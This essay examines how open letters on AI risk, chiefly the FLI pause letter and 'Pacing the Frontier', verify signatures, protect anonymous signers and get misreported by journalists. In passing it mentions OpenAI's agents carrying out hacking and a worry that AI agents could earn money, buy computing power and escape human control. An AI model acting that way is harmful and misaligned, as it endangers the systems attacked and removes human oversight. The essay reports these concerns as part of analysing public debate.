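Checking signatures takes time, and a letter gets most of its attention in the first few days. One participant in the *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* discussion had helped run an earlier petition supporting the blogger Scott Alexander. One of the petition's two organisers read every name before it went up. They held back any names they were unsure about and updated the list only every hour or two. The participant estimated that checking emails for the pause letter would have delayed high-profile names by 6 to 48 hours.

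That would have been a minor drawback. The institute deleted LeCun's name soon after it appeared, but he had already heard about it. Another participant pointed out that most of the damage to the letter's reputation was already done. Removing false names afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for not publishing them.

A check that keeps out impostors will usually lose some real supporters too. The Center for AI Safety had this problem in May 2023. A critic complained that few new names were appearing and that public interest would soon fade, and suggested recruiting volunteers to help. Some genuine signers had also overlooked the confirmation email, so the centre made it more noticeable.

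Organisers cannot check every name on a long list thoroughly. At five minutes per name, checking 1,000 names takes 83 hours and checking 30,000 takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Vice reported that more than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter while the institute was still verifying signatures, so that total probably included many names nobody had checked.

A sensible compromise is to contact the best-known signers directly and use quicker checks for everyone else. In the example of 1,000 names, spending half an hour on each of the twenty best-known would take ten hours and prevent most of the 14% loss. The Future of Life Institute's "verified" label follows this approach. Unlike a single total, it also shows readers which names have had the stronger check.

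### Anonymous and pseudonymous signers

A real person whose name is falsely added to a letter can complain. The Future of Life Institute gives an address for people who believe they were listed in error, and the Leiden Declaration has a form for reporting impersonation. Its moderators review each report rather than removing the name automatically, which stops opponents from using false complaints to delete genuine signers.

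None of this works for an entry such as "Anonymous — Google", because it names no one who could deny having signed. Outsiders have to trust the organiser, so anonymous entries need stricter checks than named ones.

Readers can depend less on that trust by counting only the named signers. *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 of them on its first day, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The 2024 letter on the right to warn depended much more on trust, because six of its 13 signers were anonymous, as The Hill reported.

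Some entries give only a first name. The first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, lists "Jun" at Google and "Shu" at Anthropic. An outsider could hardly find the right Jun among Google's employees, so such entries are almost as hard to audit as anonymous ones.

"Roon", a member of OpenAI's technical staff, is easier to check despite the pseudonym. Many people in AI know him by that name from social media, and he discussed his signature in public. According to a post that Mowshowitz quoted, he signed under his real name and the organisers "decided it's cooler" to list him as roon. The organisers could therefore check his identity, and readers could look for confirmation from an account they already knew. Readers can learn more from a pseudonym that someone has used for years than from an unfamiliar legal name, though they learn nothing from a pseudonym with no history.

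### Confirming employment without publishing names

Work email conveniently proves employment, but it is risky for an employee who fears retaliation, because companies can often read messages on their own systems. Sending a badge photograph from a private address avoids this risk, though the photograph is easier to forge. In either case, the organiser then holds a list of people who wanted to stay anonymous, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

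An independent third party, such as a law firm or a university, could reduce these risks in the following way:

1. The employee proves to the third party who they are and where they work, for example by showing a badge and a passport on a video call.
2. The third party checks that the employee has not already signed, and tells the organiser only that one more person from that company has joined.
3. An auditor from a separate organisation re-examines a random sample of the anonymous signers, under a duty of confidentiality.
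4. The third party deletes the evidence and publishes the auditor's result.

The sample doesn't have to be large. If 27 of 267 anonymous signers (about 10%) were false, an auditor who checked 30 of the 267 would have only about a 3% chance of missing all the false ones.

The audit has to happen before the evidence is deleted. Keeping the evidence for longer allows more checking but leaves signers exposed for longer. If the list stays open after the deletion, the third party also needs a way to recognise people who try to sign twice. It could turn each work email address into a scrambled code and keep only the code. An employer could scramble every address in its staff directory the same way and look for matches, so the third party has to mix in a secret key and keep it from both the employer and the organiser.

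Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. With a blind signature, the third party confirms that someone is an employee and then signs a digital token whose contents it cannot see. The employee later sends the token to the organiser over an anonymous connection. The organiser can check that the third party signed the token, but the token would not reveal who submitted it, even if the two compared records. An employee could then add a frank comment without the organiser or the third party knowing who wrote it. The third party would still know who had requested a token, though not who had used one.

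None of these methods hides someone who works at a very small company. If a start-up has 15 employees and 12 sign by name, an anonymous signer from that company must be one of the other three. The organiser can protect that person by grouping small companies together, but readers then cannot tell which company the signer works for.

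## What signatories meant and how reports misstate it

Checking a signature confirms that a person signed a letter, but not what they meant by signing. Two people can sign the same sentence for different reasons, and a journalist may then summarise the sentence as a request neither made.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signers of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter why they had signed. The two, both students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT. They sent 143 emails and heard from 37 people, of whom they interviewed 21. The rest answered questionnaires.

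Almost none of the 37 had much hope when they signed that AI companies would pause for six months, and several doubted a pause was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he had neither expected nor hoped for one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

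These signatories mainly wanted to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he thought could make a difference where a thousand signatures could not. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

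Their worries also differed from the letter's. A few shared its concern about human extinction, including the software researcher James Koppel. He argued that even a 1% chance of extinction was enough reason not to build powerful AI. Many others were more worried about current problems such as misinformation, fraud, job losses and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. They all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. A signature on the pause letter was therefore good evidence of that belief, but much weaker evidence that the signer feared extinction or wanted the pause.

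The study has several weaknesses. About three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution, so most of the people approached could have wanted the pause even if every respondent doubted it. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was small and biased, and they rarely said exactly how many people held a given view. At least one interviewee, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. Most interviews took place in late April and early May, after a month of public criticism, so some signers may have played down their original support.

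The length of the pause letter probably explains some of the disagreement. A signer had to accept several paragraphs of argument along with the request. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told the students that he had weighed it up and agreed "on average". *Pacing the Frontier* is much shorter, so its signers had less to disagree with.

### What the headlines said about *Pacing the Frontier*

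*Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could slow AI development later, not for a slowdown now. Several news outlets reported it as a call for a slowdown. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, opened by saying that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but gave the actual request in the next sentence. The subtitle of MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) made the same claim as ABC7's opening. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, omitted the condition, but the line below it said that the staff wanted tools for slowing AI "if necessary".

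Other journalists described the letter accurately. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote that the letter "is not a call to stop". The headline above the article said AI insiders had asked Washington "for a way to slow AI down". Adding "for a way" would have made Notebookcheck's headline accurate too.

The error makes the signers look braver than they were, since asking for tools put their own projects and shares at little risk. Readers who saw only the headlines would have taken each signature as stronger evidence of concern than it was. They might also have accused the signers of hypocrisy when the companies released new models that autumn, although the signers had not asked the companies to stop.

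Axios similarly overstated Sam Altman's position when it reported that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. The words it quoted were "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". Three days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had talked to the White House about building tools that would preserve the government's option to pace development in future. The second report is closer to the petition and to Altman's statement on a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He did agree with Anthropic, but on something narrower than the word "slow" suggests.

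Some summaries understated the signers' views instead. Peter Wildeford, the policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said in an interview that Mowshowitz quoted, "I don't think anyone wants to stop AI now". That describes the letter's text well, but some signers wanted to go considerably further.

### The range of views behind one sentence

The personal comments that some signers added to *Pacing the Frontier* include very different opinions about slowing down.

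| Signer | Employer | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace is not yet dangerous, but it is important to have the option to slow down |
| Dawn Song | Meta | Pacing is a potentially extreme measure that the world may never need |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so people should research it before a crisis |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
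| Grace Atwood | Anthropic | Slowing down means moving more effort into safety research, not reducing the pace of research |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI | Automated AI research may be the wrong target, but other capabilities may justify pacing now |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments should impose binding rules on frontier AI now |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future is frightening |

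Moore and Clyde both work at OpenAI and signed the same request, but they would probably disagree about a treaty that slowed American companies first. Atwood's definition of slowing down would allow AI research to continue at full speed. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, supported international cooperation but wrote that "much more clarity" was needed about what pacing meant.

The commenters may not be typical of signers. Only about 6% of first-day signers left a comment, and people with strong or unusual opinions have more reason to write one. But the comments do show that people with each of these opinions signed, so a reader cannot infer any one of them from a name on the list.

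Sympathetic readers can overinterpret a signature too. Mowshowitz wrote that the letter showed "unmistakably" that many employees expected AI research to accelerate soon and were "terrified" of what might follow. Some were certainly afraid, including Max Kaufmann of Anthropic, who wrote that he was "quite scared" by the pace of progress. But Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, and signed because he considered the chance of a catastrophe high enough to take seriously. The letter itself supports the weaker conclusion that over a thousand employees saw a real risk of AI progress outrunning human control.

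### Ambiguity as a drafting choice

Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft and objected that its wording concealed what the signers believed. His main example was the phrase "address emerging risks", which he thought was doing "double duty". He expected the public to think of the hacking by OpenAI's agents that month, but suspected that some signers were thinking of machines that would one day replace humanity. He also complained that the references to security measures and oversight made the problem look solvable by ordinary methods.

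Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right decision, because employees could support preparations without endorsing a particular view of the danger. He thought security and oversight were necessary, even if not sufficient, and that people could argue later about what else was needed. Soares considered the word "pace" evasive, but Mowshowitz defended it because it separated the proposal from earlier campaigns to pause or shut down AI.

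Mowshowitz and Soares were partly judging the letter by different standards. Mowshowitz wanted a text that would persuade the government and attract many signers, while Soares wanted one that told the public how bad the signers thought the situation was. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 fear human extinction and 400 worry only about incidents like the hacking. If 60% of both groups sign an ambiguous letter, it gets 300 signatures, but only 20% of the signers fear extinction. If 60% of the first group and 5% of the second sign an explicit letter, it gets 80 signatures, but 75% of the signers fear extinction.

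Soares is right that the ambiguous letter is less informative about what employees believe. But it was explicit about one danger, that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and Soares himself called that passage "solid". The letter was ambiguous mainly about how bad a loss of control would be and what governments should do to prevent it.

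It could also cause trouble later. If Congress considered a bill to impose a speed limit, its supporters might cite the letter as evidence that AI employees wanted one, and signers such as Moore could truthfully reply that they had never agreed to that.

### Crediting the wrong speaker

giga.law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Ask U.S. Government to 'Deliberately Pace' AI Development* named the two companies as the ones making the request. As the article below the headline explained, employees had made it and the companies had endorsed it. Only the endorsement states a company's own position, which outsiders can later compare with its conduct.

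The two companies endorsed slightly different things. OpenAI wrote that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic supported the petition as a whole, and told CNN that the tools should include "the ability to slow it", according to ABC7. Google did not immediately respond. Meta declined to comment, so we can't infer its position from its chief scientist's signature.

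Several signers tried to prevent this confusion. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that she had signed "in a personal capacity", and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta added that he did not speak for the company. Such a disclaimer makes less difference when the signer runs the company. Anthropic, for example, mentioned Amodei's signature in its own endorsement, using his name to support its corporate position.

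Reports can also present a personal essay as a company's view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) drew on an essay that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written in a personal capacity. Ball thought humans could lose control of AI agents that earned their own money and bought their own computing power. His job makes the essay useful evidence of what people at OpenAI are discussing, but the essay doesn't show that OpenAI was begging for a slowdown. When Ball signed the July letter, he wrote that he did not know "whether or when" slowing down would be necessary.

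People also mistake a letter or an endorsement for the view of a whole workforce. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was glad that the statement was "consensus across labs", and the head of a watchdog group told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" in the industry. Yet most employees of these companies had not signed, and their managers' endorsement and colleagues' signatures cannot establish what they thought. It would have been accurate to report agreement among senior researchers at rival companies, which is still remarkable.

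Reports sometimes merge two statements. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative AI, describes the 2023 letters as calls for a pause. It repeats the criticism that some of the main signers ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. But the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, which did not mention a pause. The criticism applies better to Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who signed the pause letter, though neither controlled a system as powerful as GPT-4 at the time.

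### Researchers cited in support of a letter they rejected

The pause letter's organisers also cited researchers who disagreed with them. The letter opened by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper does warn about large language models, but over concerns such as biased training data, environmental harm and fluent text that misleads readers. It argues that these models produce language without understanding it.

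Bender, Gebru and two co-authors publicly rejected the letter within days, arguing that it focused on imagined future systems and neglected the harm companies were already causing. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that citing a researcher meant only that the researcher supported the sentence with the citation, not the whole letter.

Tegmark's rule is reasonable, and scholars often cite their opponents. But the rule does not fully answer the complaint, because researchers who deny that language models understand anything could also object to the phrase "human-competitive intelligence". The organisers could have avoided the dispute by citing the paper for a narrower claim, such as that companies were building large models without enough attention to their risks. A footnote is weaker evidence of support than a signature, because nobody asks researchers for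 consent before citing them.

### What people say anonymously

Employees who can't be identified have less reason to warn about AI just to please their employers or attract investors. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the anonymized views of 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so previously. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

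The employees named the same danger in *Pacing the Frontier* almost a year later, so for this group at least, the public warning matches what people said in private. One company researcher told the interviewers that leaders "talk openly" about such worries and encourage staff to think about them. This is evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger for outsiders. But some sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

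The interviewees agreed much less about remedies. They were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if a company crossed them. One researcher at a frontier company called verifying compliance "a nightmare". Almost all favoured some form of transparency. So the anonymous interviews support the letter's diagnosis better than they support any particular method of slowing down.

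Many of the researchers also expected AI companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use. In their abstract, Field and colleagues report that 17 of 25 expected this, but in their results they report half of the 20 who answered clearly. Either figure suggests a gap in the letter, whose signers proposed to build on existing work to monitor "frontier model releases". That monitoring would miss any system a company never released, a problem Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised in his comment on the letter.

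The interview sample probably overrepresents worried people. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and the team found ten of them through recommendations or contacts made at a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published machine learning papers, and 111 replied. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks a danger is real but exaggerated could sincerely sign a mildly worded letter.

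The two studies also differ on how people in industry see the risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents in Field's survey gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks were overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. In the interviews, researchers at frontier companies took the danger more seriously than academics did. The results probably differ because the survey's "industry" group covered machine learning engineers in general, while the interviewees worked at the few companies that build the most advanced models. The survey groups were also small, with only about 18 industry respondents and 10 safety researchers.

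Executives' public estimates of the danger are higher than most researchers' survey answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's prediction of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a figure below Amodei's range. The two questions differ, and executives may know more than the average researcher, but the comparison is a reason not to describe his estimate as the whole field's view.

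The anonymous comments on *Pacing the Frontier* vary about as much as the signed ones. An Anthropic employee was terrified that society was unprepared and wrote that colleagues were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four. A Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models, but feared that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals.

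### Messages disclosed through litigation

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the OpenAI founders' private emails public. In early 2015, Altman wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email reveals a competitive motive that readers of the public warning could not have known about, though Altman does not appear to have dismissed the danger in private.

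The founders' private and public statements differed more on OpenAI's plans. When they announced it in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit.

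These emails are a better guide to what the founders thought in 2015 and 2016 than to what AI executives think now. Both sides in a lawsuit also choose which messages to publicise, so an email that looks revealing may be missing context. Despite these limits, the emails suggest that outsiders should trust a company's warnings about AI somewhat more than its account of what it will do.

### How to read a reported statement

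A reader can catch most misreporting in a few minutes by checking five things:

1. **The text.** Read the original statement, or at least the words inside quotation marks, before relying on a summary. Altman said "pace", and "slow" was the journalists' word.
2. **The signer.** Check that the person signed this statement and not a similar one, and that they signed it themselves. The authors of a paper in a footnote have not signed anything.
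3. **The capacity.** Find out whether the signer was speaking personally or for an employer. If a company endorsed the statement separately, read the endorsement, because it may be narrower.
4. **The date.** Signature totals and opinions both change. Notebookcheck wrote that more than 1,290 people had signed on 28 July, but the list saved that day had 1,134 names.
5. **The request.** Write down who is supposed to do what, when, and under what conditions. For *Pacing the Frontier*, the answer is that the US government should support the development of tools now, for use if the world needs them later. An employee who signed it and went back to training models the next morning was not contradicting the letter.
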